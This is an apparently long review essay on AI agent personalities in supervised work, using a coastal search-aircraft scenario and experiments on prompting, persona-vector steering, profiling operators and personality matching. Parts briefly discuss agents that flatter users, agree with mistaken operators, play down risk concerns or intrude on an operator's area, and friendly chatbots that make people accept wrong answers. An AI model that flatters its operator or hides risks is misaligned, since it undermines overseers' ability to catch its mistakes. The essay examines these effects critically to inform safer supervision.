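Encouragement was the most common of the three, and teams that got proportionally more of it tended to score lower. In one 15-minute mission, an agent told its team 38 times to keep going and do its best teamwork, and congratulated it 11 times on adapting its behaviour, which is about one message every 18 seconds.

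Williams and colleagues write that encouragement harmed performance, but correlations can't establish this. The six agents differed in many ways besides how often they gave praise, and an agent may have encouraged some teams because they were struggling. On the other hand, several of the messages congratulated players on a success, which should have made praise more common in good teams. The correlations are also modest, with the largest corresponding to about 10% of the variation in scores. Still, if the coast agent can send only one message, "the boat by the headland has already been checked" is a safer choice than "great search!"

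In ASIST's fourth study, teams disposed of bombs in Minecraft with one of two new AI advisers. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) analyses 1,095 of these missions, played by 276 people. Players rated their own team's work more highly when the team had scored well. They did not rate the adviser more highly in those missions, even on whether its recommendations had improved the score. Perhaps they didn't hold the adviser responsible for the result, or perhaps they couldn't tell whether it had helped. In either case, a developer could not have used the team's ratings to judge whether an adviser was any good.

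In ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024), Adam Fouse of the research company Aptima, one of the programme's evaluators, called the agents' ability to supply the right information at the right time "a bit limited". These agents came before the current language models, which can follow a team's conversation far better. The advisers in the fourth study couldn't take free-text replies, so players had to choose from the agent's prepared answers. A modern adviser might well do better, and researchers could test one using ASIST's public data and game.

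### Would trained operators react in the same way?

Short experiments with students can show what causes an immediate reaction. Lawrence assigned people to the two robots at random, so the robot's conduct, including its winning, is the likely cause of the difference in discomfort. A trained pilot would probably also dislike a robot that took her things. But an hour in a laboratory can't show whether she would still mind after six months, or whether her work would suffer. Lawrence also raises the first question, noting that people might get used to a robot's violations or become more annoyed by them.

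The participants in these experiments also were not supervising the machines. Lawrence's robot was an opponent, and the ASIST agents were advisers that watched the people. A player whose robot opponent holds up her turn can only wait, whereas an operator can order an agent out of her search area, ground it, or have an engineer add a rule. This control may make a violation less upsetting for the operator, but each correction takes time that she would otherwise spend on the search.

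Training probably also affects how much team advisers help. Most of the ASIST agents' advice concerned basic teamwork, such as answering requests and sharing information. Strangers who have just met in a game should gain the most from this advice, but even they didn't clearly benefit. A trained crew already has procedures for these things, so general reminders would probably help it less. An agent that knew the crew's own norms could give more specific advice, such as pointing out a skipped handover call, but the ASIST advisers weren't built to learn those norms.

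Researchers could use the fourth study to partly examine the effect of experience, by checking whether veteran players benefited more or less from the advisers than beginners did. Players could return as often as they liked, and although many played only once, one completed 131 missions. But even the veterans were mostly young men, with an average age of 20, playing a game in which they could lose only points.

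A better test would have working operators supervise an agent for several weeks. On some flights, the agent would enter the operator's search area uninvited, and on others it would wait for permission. Researchers would then have to separate two effects on her work. The intrusion itself takes up some of her time because she has to move out of the way, as she would for any other obstacle. If norms matter for the reasons their advocates give, her work should also suffer afterwards, because she keeps glancing at an agent she no longer expects to stay out of her area. To detect this second effect, the researchers would need to compare how much sea she covers, and how many of the agent's mistakes she catches, in the half hour after the agent has left, between the two kinds of flight.

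## How is a personality given to an agent, and how does it read the operator's?

A designer can write "stay out of the operator's search area" as a rule and check whether the agent obeys it. "Be agreeable" is much vaguer, so the designer must first decide what an agreeable agent would do differently. An agent that adapts to its operator's personality also needs some way to measure it.

### Personality in the aircraft and at the console

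In 2007, when each unmanned aircraft needed several people to operate it, the US Department of Defense wanted one operator to control several aircraft. Woodley and colleagues expected that operator to need automated assistants, and in *Agents with Personality* they proposed two layers of personality, one in each aircraft and one in the interface. The aircraft's traits were meant to help the system manage the fleet without a complex plan for every flight, and the interface's traits were meant to make its feedback and advice more personable.

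On the coast, for example, a cautious aircraft might turn back for fuel earlier than a bold one. A cheerful interface might congratulate the operator when the aircraft landed, which would change how she hears about the flight but not where the aircraft goes. "Personality" is a loose word for the aircraft's caution, since a minimum fuel reserve would have the same effect and she could read the reserve on the screen.

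The paper presented an architecture and mock-ups of the control screen. Its abstract mentions no test with operators, but asserts that personable feedback and advice lead to better performance than bare facts. A year earlier, *Designing Computer Agents with Facial Personality to Improve Human-Machine Collaboration* (Tidball, 2006), a thesis supervised by the paper's co-author Jennie Gallimore, had found no such benefit from an agent's face. People ranked objects by their survival value while an agent with a happy or sad face offered two written suggestions. The face made no significant difference to their scores or to how many suggestions they used, but the accuracy of the suggestions affected both. Tidball thought the face may have failed because people never had to look at it.

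Gallimore and Sasanka Prabhala, who co-wrote the 2007 paper, had first asked whether people perceive personality in software at all. In their 2005 studies, which Tidball summarises, people rated a computer team-mate, a real one or an ideal one on the 30 narrower traits that make up the Big Five. They perceived personality in the computer team-mates, but their impressions differed from person to person. Their ideal team-mate was extraverted, agreeable, conscientious and not neurotic. In later work by Prabhala and Gallimore, two voice-only agents guided people through navigation tasks in a simulation, and people could again tell the personalities apart.

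Turning a trait into behaviour proved harder. *Expression of Personality through Avatars* (Cloud-Buckner, Sellick and colleagues, 2009) describes two animated campus guides designed with opposite personalities, using a list of behaviours for each of 16 narrow traits. The friendly guide joked and smiled widely, and the orderly one described regular study times. Thirty-five people watched and rated the guides. They recognised 13 of the 16 traits, but saw no difference in cooperation and rated the wrong guide as more orderly and more intellectual.

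The orderly guide was also meant to be nervous, and viewers commented on stuttering, forgetfulness and disorganisation, so its nervousness may have hidden its orderliness. When one guide mentioned living with parents, some viewers saw sensible budgeting and others saw a lack of independence. A coast agent that double-checks every order could seem conscientious to one operator and slow-witted to another.

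### Prompts, training and steering

Before language models, designers mostly expressed personality through rules about wording, voice and movement. Janowski, Ritschel and André (2022) review many of these rules in *Adaptive artificial personalities*. A synthetic voice seems more extraverted when it is faster, louder, higher and more varied in pitch. This could be a problem at a control console, because a fast, loud, high voice also sounds like an emergency.

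Designers can now simply describe a character in the prompt, the instructions a language model receives before it answers. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, built such descriptions with a method called Personality Prompting, or P². For extraversion, it works roughly like this (the wording here is illustrative):

1. A person writes a plain instruction: "You are an extraverted person."
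2. Words from psychological research replace the trait's name: "You are outgoing, talkative, energetic and assertive."
3. The model expands these words into a portrait: "You speak first in a briefing. You enjoy a crowded room, and you would rather talk a problem through than think about it alone."

The portrait then goes before the question the model has to answer. To lower a trait, the model supplies opposites of the keywords, such as "quiet" and "reserved". An extraverted coast agent might write "All done here, and I've got an hour of fuel left. Shall I take your northern strip?", while an introverted one might write "Area complete. Fuel 60 min. Available."

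*Personality-Driven AI Agents* (Garg, M and DeLaPena, 2026) translates trait scores into rules of conduct for a coding agent. The "Cautious Guardian" scores 5 out of 5 for conscientiousness and 4 for neuroticism, so its instructions are to validate its work extensively and point out risks. The "Decision Builder" scores 4 for openness and extraversion but 2 for neuroticism, so its instructions are to propose alternatives, work independently and sound confident.

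A developer could probably delete the scores, keep the rules and get the same agent. The rules also affect more than style. The Decision Builder's low neuroticism meant playing down concerns about risk, and a supervisor needs to hear those concerns to decide what to check.

Training builds the character into the model itself. Developers collect examples of how the model should and shouldn't behave, and adjust its internal settings until it tends to behave like the good examples. The prompt then doesn't have to describe the character. But an operator can't read the character as she could read a prompt, and changing it may require more training.

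*Steering* changes the model's internal activity while it writes. A language model represents the text it is working on as long lists of numbers, called activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how to find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait. Starting from a description of the trait in ordinary language, an automated procedure collects activations from answers that show the trait and answers that don't. It averages each group and subtracts:

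*v* = (average with the trait) − (average without the trait)

The result, *v*, is called a *persona vector*. To steer the model, software adds a multiple of it to the current activations *h*:

new *h* = *h* + *αv*

A positive *α* strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Real models have thousands of activations at each step, but suppose one had only two, which averaged (3, 1) in cheerful answers and (1, 2) in flat ones. The cheerfulness vector would be the difference, (2, −1). With *α* = 0.5, activations of (2, 2) would become (3, 1.5), which is closer to the cheerful average.

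The same vector can also be used to measure the trait, because software can calculate how far the activations lie in the trait's direction. A deployer could use this to notice that an agent has started to flatter its operator, perhaps before the flattery is obvious in its messages. Researchers have also extracted ten vectors for the Big Five, one for each end of each trait, and combined them to control several traits at once. However, steering requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks, and steering too strongly can degrade the model's answers.

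### Has the agent's behaviour changed?

The easiest check is to give the model a personality questionnaire. Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, now a very old model, how accurately each of 120 statements described it, such as "You feel comfortable around people". They also had it write short essays about what it would do in various situations. Fifty people compared essays written with a P² personality prompt to essays written without one, and judged whether the trait had gone up or down.

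| Trait to increase | Questionnaire score (1–5), no prompt | Plain instruction | P² portrait | Judges who noticed the increase in the essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.50 | 4.12 | 4.54 | 77% |
| Conscientiousness | 3.83 | 4.96 | 4.92 | 73% |
| Extraversion | 4.00 | 4.58 | 4.58 | 90% |
| Agreeableness | 3.58 | 4.46 | 5.00 | 88% |
| Neuroticism | 3.12 | 2.83 | 3.75 | 68% |

For extraversion and conscientiousness, the plain instruction did as well as the portrait, but telling the model to be neurotic slightly lowered its neuroticism score. The portraits also changed traits they were not meant to change. The extraverted portrait raised conscientiousness from 3.83 to 4.54 and lowered neuroticism from 3.12 to 1.58. A deployer who only wants a chattier agent could therefore get one that also expresses less worry.

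The questionnaire scores are weak evidence that a model will behave differently at work. If its prompt describes somebody who loves crowds, it can infer the matching answer to a question about crowds. Even without such a prompt, GPT-3.5's answers to questions about the same trait varied more than a typical person's did, for all five traits, although Jiang and colleagues describe its consistency as human-level. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) tested the link to behaviour directly and found that instructions to adopt a persona shifted models' questionnaire answers as intended but had little or inconsistent effect on what they did in other tasks.

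The essays are a better test because the model has to apply the trait to a situation, such as noticing a strange smell in the office late at night. But they still describe what the model would do rather than what it does. Each percentage also appears to rest on a single essay. When the model was supposed to be less conscientious, only 45% of the judges noticed, slightly below chance.

Garg and colleagues counted what their agents did while 14 professional developers used them to tidy up code. The Cautious Guardian averaged 5 validation steps and 5.6 statements about risk per session, and the Decision Builder proposed the most alternatives. The developers noticed the warnings, rating the Guardian 4.1 out of 5 for signalling risks, compared with 2.1 for the ordinary agent. They did not reliably notice differences in how proactive or collaborative the agents were.

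These counts confirm that the agents followed their instructions. All 42 sessions also ended with working code, which may mean the task was too easy to reveal any harm. Someone designing the coast agent could replay the same fuel leak under each personality and check that the warning comes at the same moment and is just as clear.

### Estimating the operator's traits

The simplest way to learn about an operator's personality is to ask her. A ten-question survey, like the one Ju and Aral used, takes a minute or two. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, measured the Big Five traits of 131 people before they spent two hours supervising several simulated aircraft. Volunteers in a study have little reason to misrepresent themselves, but an operator whose employer will see her answers has an obvious reason to say she is calm and thorough even if she isn't.

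An agent could instead infer its operator's traits from what she writes. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) tested this on 555 interviews with people who had also filled in a Big Five questionnaire. The highest correlation between any model's estimate of a trait and their questionnaire score was 0.27, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The models also tended to give people moderate or high scores.

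A correlation of 0.27 doesn't help much in judging one person's personality. If scores are normally distributed, someone the model places in the upper half for a trait has about a 59% chance of belonging there, compared with 50% by chance. Newer models may do better, but an operator's messages contain less information than an interview. If her unit's radio procedure requires short, flat messages, an agent could misread them as a sign of introversion.

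The operator's behaviour at the console is just as ambiguous. She may open the fuel display every two minutes because she is conscientious, or because a gauge failed last week.

An agent can also adjust its own manner during use. Janowski and colleagues distinguish this from setting a personality in advance, and one of their examples is a storytelling robot with adjustable extraversion. The coast agent could start with moderately chatty messages and become terser whenever the operator mutes it, without needing to know whether she is an extravert.

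### When is a trait worth knowing?

An agent that infers a trait has to guess both what the operator is like and what people like her want, while one that directly learns the behaviour she wants makes only one guess.

Suppose the coast agent must decide whether to send its operator the full status checklist or a summary. Of the operators in the upper half for conscientiousness, 70% want the full checklist, and 50% of the others do (the preferences here are invented). If the agent knows nothing about its operator, it should put the chance that she wants the full checklist at 60%. If it knows she is in the upper half, the chance is 70%. If it has only inferred this from her messages, and is right 59% of the time, the chance is 0.59 × 0.7 + 0.41 × 0.5, or about 62%.

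Now suppose the agent offers the checklist on each of ten flights and she accepts it three times. If its initial guess counts as much as two flights' worth of evidence, its estimates change as follows:

| What the agent knows about her conscientiousness | Before the first flight | After ten flights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| An estimate from her messages | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Her true position | 0.70 | 0.37 |

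Reading the operator's messages hardly improves even the agent's first guess, and after ten flights even an accurate personality score adds almost nothing. A trait that does predict preferences is most useful when the agent has had no chance to observe the relevant behaviour, for example with a new operator or in a rare emergency. It can also help if one score predicts many preferences, since the agent then has less to learn about each.

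People differ in which agent personality they prefer. Of the 14 developers in the coding study, seven preferred the Decision Builder, three the Cautious Guardian and one the ordinary agent, while the other three had no favourite or disliked them all. Garg and colleagues suggest adapting the agent's personality to each user, but they did not test whether the developers' own traits predicted their choices. A menu of personalities would let each developer choose without taking a personality test, and some companies already offer preset personalities this way.

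Asking people what they want also has limits. For a US Air Force report, *The role of benevolence in trust of autonomous systems*, Atkinson (2015) asked people which qualities mattered most when deciding whether to trust an autonomous system. When they had no specific situation in mind, their answers poorly predicted whether they would delegate a task to it. The qualities that mattered varied with people's personality and with the situation, including the risks they saw in it. An agent would do better to ask its operator "Do you want the full checklist before night flights?" than to ask how much she values thoroughness. If she keeps skipping the checklist, the agent should change the setting.

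### Who sees the profile?

A record that an operator prefers short checklists is fairly harmless. A record that she scores high in neuroticism could count against her in a promotion interview or an accident inquiry, even if the agent only used it to choose its wording. She can also easily correct a mistake about her checklist preference, but it is hard to prove that a personality score is wrong.

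Inferring traits from text makes this worse because it can be done without the operator's knowledge. She knows that somebody is measuring her personality when she fills in a questionnaire, but she may not know it when she reports a drifting boat to get it rescued. Low accuracy offers her little protection, because an employer may still believe a bad estimate. At 59% accuracy, the agent would place about four operators in ten in the wrong half.

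Consent means less at work than it does in an experiment. A volunteer can leave, but an operator who refuses may worry about her next assignment, and if all her colleagues agree, her refusal will stand out. European data-protection regulators therefore consider employees' consent a doubtful basis for most uses of their data. The EU's AI Act also classes a system as high-risk if it is intended to allocate tasks according to workers' personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. A coast agent that gave fewer aircraft to operators it rated as neurotic would clearly fall into that category, though one that only shortened its messages might not.

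Profiling could also damage the supervision. An operator who says "I don't like the look of that fuel reading" is doing her job, but she may keep the doubt to herself if she suspects that the system counts expressions of worry towards a neuroticism score.

An employer that still wants an agent to adapt can avoid most of these problems by storing the operator's preferred settings instead of her personality traits. She could choose to take a short questionnaire on her own device that would suggest settings such as "full checklist" or "no small talk", and her answers would then be deleted. She could change the settings at any time, and the agent would work equally well for a colleague who skipped the questionnaire. Her supervisor would have no access to her scores, and the agent would receive only the settings.

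## Does an agent's personality, or its match with the person, improve the work?

An operator who lets an agent profile her personality takes a risk, so she should get something in return. Supporters of matching expect her to work better with an agent whose personality suits hers. Most of the older experiments measured only which agents people liked, and their results conflicted. Newer experiments have begun to measure the work too.

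### Do people like agents that resemble them?

People tend to like others who resemble them, which psychologists call *similarity attraction*. But a talkative person may get on well with a quiet one who lets her talk. Psychologists call this preference for opposites *complementarity*. Researchers have found both patterns in how people respond to machines.

Nass's group found preferences for both similar and complementary personalities, as Rahman and Desai (2025) describe in *Vibe Check*. In one experiment, extraverts preferred a computer voice that sounded extraverted, although the effect was weaker with text. In another, people preferred an on-screen character whose personality complemented their own. Lee and colleagues also found in 2006 that people preferred Sony's robot dog AIBO when its personality was opposite to theirs.

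An agent's manner can also affect people differently even when it doesn't resemble any of theirs. Cassell and Bickmore's *Negotiated Collusion* (2003) describes an experiment in which 31 people looked for a flat in Boston with the help of Rea, a life-sized animated estate agent on a projection screen. A hidden experimenter controlled Rea from a script. Rea discussed only business with some people, but made small talk with others before raising delicate subjects such as money.

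Small talk raised extraverts' trust in Rea but made essentially no difference to introverts' trust. Extraverts found the conversation more satisfying with small talk, while introverts found it more satisfying without it. These results are only suggestive, because each combination of script and personality had about eight people.

Small talk also led people to rate Rea as more knowledgeable, although both scripts contained the same information about the flats. If an agent chatted with the coast operator before take-off, the operator might likewise trust its fuel estimates more, even though they were no more accurate.

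In their own experiment, Rahman and Desai tested how *strongly* an agent should express a personality. They had 150 Americans plan a day in New York with a GPT-4o-based chatbot that expressed all five traits at a low, medium or high level. (They replaced neuroticism with its opposite, emotional stability.) Each person had ten minutes to complete seven steps, from choosing a neighbourhood to producing a timetable.

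| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence (1–5) | 3.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Enjoyment (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Trust (1–7) | 5.3 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| People who finished all seven steps (of 50) | 44 | 41 | 45 |

People rated the medium version above the low one on all six questionnaire scales. The medium version scored reliably higher than the high one only on likeability and perceived intelligence. One person found the high version "exhausting" and compared it to a teenage cheerleader.

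The study did not show that any of this improved the work. Slightly fewer people finished the task with the medium version, though the difference could be due to chance, and Rahman and Desai did not assess how good the plans were. The low version was also a poor stand-in for a plain agent. Its instructions made it careless, disagreeable and anxious as well as quiet, so people had several reasons to dislike it.

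To find out whether similarity helped, Rahman and Desai compared each person's five trait scores with the agent's settings, counting low as 1, medium as 3 and high as 5:

similarity = 1 − (distance between the two sets of scores) / √80

The distance is the straight-line distance in five dimensions, and its maximum is √80. A person with the average scores in this experiment has a similarity of 0.34 to the low agent, 0.80 to the medium one and 0.62 to the high one.

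People who resembled their agent more rated it higher. But a typical person resembled the medium agent most, and that agent was also the most popular, so similarity might not be the reason for the higher ratings. When Rahman and Desai controlled for which version each person used, similarity explained only a further 2.5% of the variation in trust, a borderline result. Similarity had no reliable effect on enjoyment, likeability or perceived intelligence.

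A much larger experiment found hardly any benefit when the model's personality was similar to the person's. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 British adults spend three to five minutes discussing a topic such as space exploration with a GPT-5 chat model. They randomly made the model extraverted or introverted, and had it argue for or against the topic.

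Extraverts and introverts trusted the extraverted model about equally. Introverts trusted the introverted model less than extraverts did, which is the reverse of what similarity attraction predicts. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may have found it hard to keep a conversation going with a quiet partner. If so, the result may not apply to a console, where operators don't have to keep a conversation going with the agent.

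Opinions mattered more than personality. People found the model more trustworthy, competent and warm when it shared their view of the topic. They also called it more persuasive, but they changed their minds more after talking to a model that disagreed with them. Some of that change may not have come from the conversation, since people who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one the next time anyway.

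An operator who believes a missing boat drifted north would probably think better of an agent that agreed with her, even if the boat had drifted south and an agent that disagreed would help her more.

### The advertising experiment

Ju and Aral measured what people and agents produced together in an experiment that appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. In October 2024, they gave each of their 1,258 participants 40 minutes to work with an agent built on GPT-4o to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report.

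Every ten seconds, the software prompted the agent to send a message, rewrite the text, choose an image, generate a new one or wait. The person could see and change everything the agent did, and only the person could submit an advertisement. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or a machine until they had finished.

Each agent was randomly set high or low on each of the Big Five traits, which gave 32 possible personalities and about 39 people for each. That is too few people to compare whole personalities. Ju and Aral instead estimated the effect of each of the 25 combinations of one human trait and one agent trait.

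The teams made 7,266 advertisements. A separate group of more than 1,000 people rated the text, the image and how likely they were to click, and Ju and Aral combined these ratings into an overall score. The three largest effects of pairing on that score were all negative.

| The person is high in | The agent is set high in | Effect on overall quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Conscientiousness | −0.39 |
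| Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | −0.29 |
| Neuroticism | Conscientiousness | −0.26 |

Testing 25 combinations at the usual 5% threshold would produce one or two apparent effects by chance. Ju and Aral corrected for this, and all three results remained statistically significant.

Neither similarity nor complementarity between person and agent explains the pattern. Among the smaller effects, two fit similarity: extraverts produced better text with extraverted agents, and conscientious people did so with conscientious agents. But people high in openness also produced better text with conscientious agents. A designer would have to check each combination separately, and might have to do so again for each kind of work.

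No pairing reliably changed people's ratings of teamwork. But *What is personality pairing?*, an explainer from MIT Sloan, the business school where Aral works, lists better teamwork among the benefits of pairing conscientious people with conscientious agents. It also lists higher productivity as a benefit of pairing extraverts with conscientious agents, although that pairing harmed the quality of the advertisements most.

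Quantity and quality also moved in opposite directions for other pairings. In an earlier version of the paper, agreeable people submitted more advertisements when their agent was high in openness, but the images were worse. They submitted fewer when their agent was neurotic, but the text was better. Similarly, an agent that helped the coast operator cover more sea in an hour could lead her to miss more boats.

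### How much could matching help?

MIT Sloan's press release *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026) presents the experiment as the first real evidence that personalising AI can improve business performance. However, Ju and Aral paired people with agents at random, so they couldn't test deliberate matching. They also set every agent high or low on every trait, so they had no agent without assigned traits for comparison.

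The largest result, −0.39, is easy to misread. It doesn't mean that extraverts with conscientious agents made advertisements 0.39 standard deviations worse than everybody else's. It measures how much the effect of the agent's setting *changes* between the least extraverted person possible and the most extraverted. If *E* is a person's extraversion on a scale from 0 to 1, and her other traits stay the same, then

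effect of a conscientious agent = *b* − 0.39*E*

where *b* is the effect on the least extraverted person. The comparison is with an agent set *low* in conscientiousness. Suppose *b* is 0.15 (an invented figure).

| Extraversion (*E*) | Effect of a conscientious agent |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.15 |
| 0.25 | +0.05 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 |
| 0.75 | −0.14 |
| 1 | −0.24 |

Now suppose a quarter of a company's staff score 0.25, half score 0.5 and a quarter score 0.75. Without personality profiles, the company does best by giving everyone an agent low in conscientiousness. With profiles, it could give the least extraverted quarter a conscientious agent instead. Their advertisements would improve by 0.05 standard deviations, which would raise the company's average by only 0.01.

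The gain depends on *b*, but for this staff it would never exceed about 0.02. Matching on several traits at once might achieve more. Still, a company should compare matching with giving everyone the single best agent, and the effects of pairing look much more impressive than the gain over that agent.

The experiment offers some evidence about which agent personality might work best if everyone used the same agent. Agents set high in extraversion tended to produce better text, and agents set high in conscientiousness produced worse text, whatever the person's own traits. A company could use these findings without giving its staff a personality questionnaire.

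The agents' personalities were also weak. According to Ju and Aral, the prompts shifted the agents' measured behaviour by only 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, an agent set high on a trait would show more of it than an agent set low only 53% to 55% of the time, barely above chance. The "conscientious" agents that did badly with extraverts therefore behaved much like the ones that were supposed to be careless. Stronger personalities might have larger effects, good or bad.

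People were randomly assigned an agent, but not a personality, so extraverts may also have differed from other people in age, occupation or experience with AI. Any of these could explain why the same prompt affected them differently. In a draft from April 2026, Ju and Aral reported that people's experience with AI also changed how an agent's personality affected the advertisements. An employer can ask people about their experience with AI without building a personality profile.

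Ju and Aral have a commercial interest in the answer. They disclose in the paper that they co-founded Pairium, which sells AI personalisation services.

### From ratings to clicks

Ju and Aral also ran 2,000 advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them nearly 5 million times. A rise of one standard deviation in the rated quality of the text went with a 7.0% higher click rate. To express their largest pairing effect in clicks, they multiplied the two figures:

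0.39 × 7.0% = 2.7%

The calculation mixes two scores. The 0.39 is for overall quality, which includes the image and the raters' likelihood of clicking, whereas the 7.0% applies only to text. Ju and Aral should have multiplied the 7.0% by the pairing's effect on text and then added any effect that came through the images. An overall effect of 0.39 is compatible with a drop in text quality of 0.2 standard deviations, which would mean a loss through text of 1.4% of clicks, or a drop of 0.5, which would mean a loss of 3.5%.

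Even if the 2.7% estimate is about right, it is for two people at opposite ends of the extraversion scale. For two people a quarter of the scale apart, the same method gives 0.39 × 0.25 × 7.0%, or about 0.7%, which is seven clicks in every thousand. An advertiser that pays for millions of views might care about this, but it would be very little gain from profiling staff.

Ju and Aral also tested directly whether some pairings attracted more clicks. In the abstract of their April 2026 draft, they highlighted neurotic people paired with neurotic agents, whose advertisements got more clicks even after accounting for quality. This pairing isn't among the three that most affected the ratings, so the direct test doesn't confirm the 2.7% estimate.

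### Would a more argumentative agent help?

In the April draft, Ju and Aral suggested that the harmful pairings share a cause. Assertive or goal-driven people do worse when an agent carries out their plans without questioning them. This explanation best fits conscientious people paired with agreeable agents. It is less clear why a conscientious agent would not question a plan, and neurotic people need a separate explanation because they aren't especially assertive.

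Ju and Aral looked for support in the chat logs, which they labelled with a language model. With conscientious people, agreeable agents pushed back in 3 messages per thousand and less agreeable agents in 4. That difference can hardly explain why the advertisements were worse. Agents rarely pushed back whatever their personality, so the experiment can't show what would happen if they did it often.

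Two experiments from 2025 did include argumentative agents. In both, groups of three, made up of either people alone or people and AI agents, chatted by text for ten minutes. Nobody told the human members that some of their teammates might be machines. The agents were either supportive and gave plenty of encouragement, or contrarian and often challenged the others.

*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied 905 people. Some ranked salvaged items by how useful they would be after a winter plane crash, while others discussed an ethical dilemma or wrote a story. Contrarian agents lowered outside raters' scores for discussion quality. They also lowered *psychological safety*, people's sense that they can speak up without embarrassment or punishment. Supportive agents improved discussion quality but did not affect psychological safety.

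Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human–AI Collaboration*, asked 224 students to invent film plots. Groups with a contrarian agent challenged ideas and reflected on their work more, though the agent made most of the challenges. Students in these groups were less satisfied and felt less safe, and their plots were no more creative.

Disagreement doesn't automatically improve the work. Ju and Aral's explanation could still be right, because a contrarian agent objects whether or not it has found a mistake.

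| | Contrarian agent | Selective agent |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to the 10 mistaken orders | 9 | 9 |
| Objections to the 90 sound orders | 72 | 9 |
| Share of objections that are right | 11% | 50% |

Both agents object to the same number of mistakes. But the operator would have to consider 81 objections from the contrarian agent to find nine that matter, and she would probably stop listening after a morning. To become selective, the agent needs to get better at recognising mistakes, and adjusting its agreeableness won't achieve that by itself.

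A supportive agent won't necessarily improve the work either. It may have helped Yan and colleagues' groups because strangers in a ten-minute chat need encouragement to contribute. An operator giving orders to her own aircraft doesn't need that encouragement. Good discussion also doesn't guarantee a good result, since a group can discuss a task well and still choose the wrong items for surviving a blizzard.

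### From advertisements to aircraft

Making advertisements with an agent resembled supervision in some ways, since the person watched the agent work, could undo what it did, and had to approve the final product. That is close to management by consent, at least at the last step. Many people now supervise AI agents in much the same way when the agents draft reports or presentations, so the experiment is more relevant to them than to a pilot.

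But there is no single correct advertisement, and a bad one does little harm. Raters judged what the person and the agent made together, and nobody counted how many of the agent's mistakes the person caught. On the coast, good average performance could hide a rare but serious error. An operator might cover more sea with a well-matched agent on 99 flights, then accept its wrong label for a capsized boat on the hundredth.

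Trip planning is further from supervision. The chatbot led people through the steps and asked what they wanted, so they were more like customers than supervisors. The three-person chats are further still, because people thought the agents were their equals and could not give them orders. The sessions in those two experiments and in Ju and Aral's were also too short to show whether a personality that people enjoyed at first would later annoy them.

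Liking and output did not always change together. Rahman and Desai's travellers liked the medium agent best but were no more likely to finish with it. Some of Ju and Aral's pairings changed the advertisements without reliably changing what people thought of the teamwork. Asking operators which agent they prefer would tell a deployer something about their comfort, but the deployer could easily choose the wrong agent for the job.

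Another problem is that a trait that helps in one task may be dangerous in another. Ju and Aral's largest result supports giving a very extraverted person an agent low in conscientiousness. Such an agent might take more risks with an advertisement's headline, but on an aircraft it might skip items on the launch checklist. Nobody should make a rescue aircraft's agent less careful to suit the operator's temperament.

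A designer could vary only the agents' manner, for instance by making one chatty and another terse, while keeping them all equally careful. Ju and Aral's results can't show whether matching manner alone to the person would help, because their prompts could change what an agent did as well as how it wrote.

A proper test would randomly assign operators to a plain agent, an agent with whichever single personality works best on average, or an agent matched to their traits. Profiling would be worthwhile only if operators with matched agents did better than those given the best single personality. If matching improved performance by 0.1 standard deviations, researchers who measured each operator once would need about 1,600 operators in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and few organisations have that many people supervising aircraft.

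A unit could instead compare each operator's own work with two different agents. On training flights, she might use a terse agent half the time and a chatty one the other half, in random order. The software would plant 100 known errors in each agent's labels, and researchers would count how many she caught. They would usually detect a difference as large as 70 caught with one agent and 87 with the other, but would miss smaller ones. This would measure her work directly, without needing her personality scores, though the result might not favour the agent she likes best.

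## Can a likeable agent make supervision worse?

A likeable agent may weaken supervision, and critics of friendly agents expect this to happen in three steps. Social cues, such as a name, a joke or a kind word, raise the operator's trust, her trust leads her to check less of the agent's work, and more of its mistakes then get through. Any of these steps could fail. She might enjoy the agent's jokes but still think it is bad at recognising boats, or she might trust it completely but check every label because her unit requires it.

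Friendliness could also do harm without making her less careful. An agent trained to please people may agree with her when she is wrong, which gives her more mistakes to catch. The evidence for this is stronger than for the three steps.

### Do people check a friendly agent less?

Several experiments support the first step. Small talk raised extraverts' trust in the estate agent Rea, and people trusted the patient cockpit aid more than an impatient one that was wrong just as often. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a study in which people trusted an extraverted AI financial adviser more, although its guidance was worse. But it also cites one in which a warm manner did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot.

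Their own experiment comes closest to testing the whole chain. They asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Some people saw plain answers, while others saw the same answers with emojis, "Amazing question!" at the start and a cheerful offer of more help at the end. Everyone could search the web or consult another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

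People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources, as the second step predicts. But Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, and anyone who had checked carefully would have found that the chatbot was often wrong. So checking may have lowered people's trust, rather than trust making them check less.

The friendly style had no detectable effect on checking. Habit mattered far more, since 82 people opened ordinary web pages for every question and 63 never did. Yet people accepted more wrong answers from the friendly chatbot than from the plain one. Yazan and colleagues think warmth nudges people towards the chatbot's answer when their sources conflict. The estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, although it just missed statistical significance. So the friendly style probably made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether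 it was right or wrong.

It didn't significantly reduce the number of questions people got right, either. Each question had four options, so someone could switch from one wrong option to the chatbot's wrong option without lowering their score. On the coast there are only two labels, so an operator who switches to a wrong label always gives up the right one.

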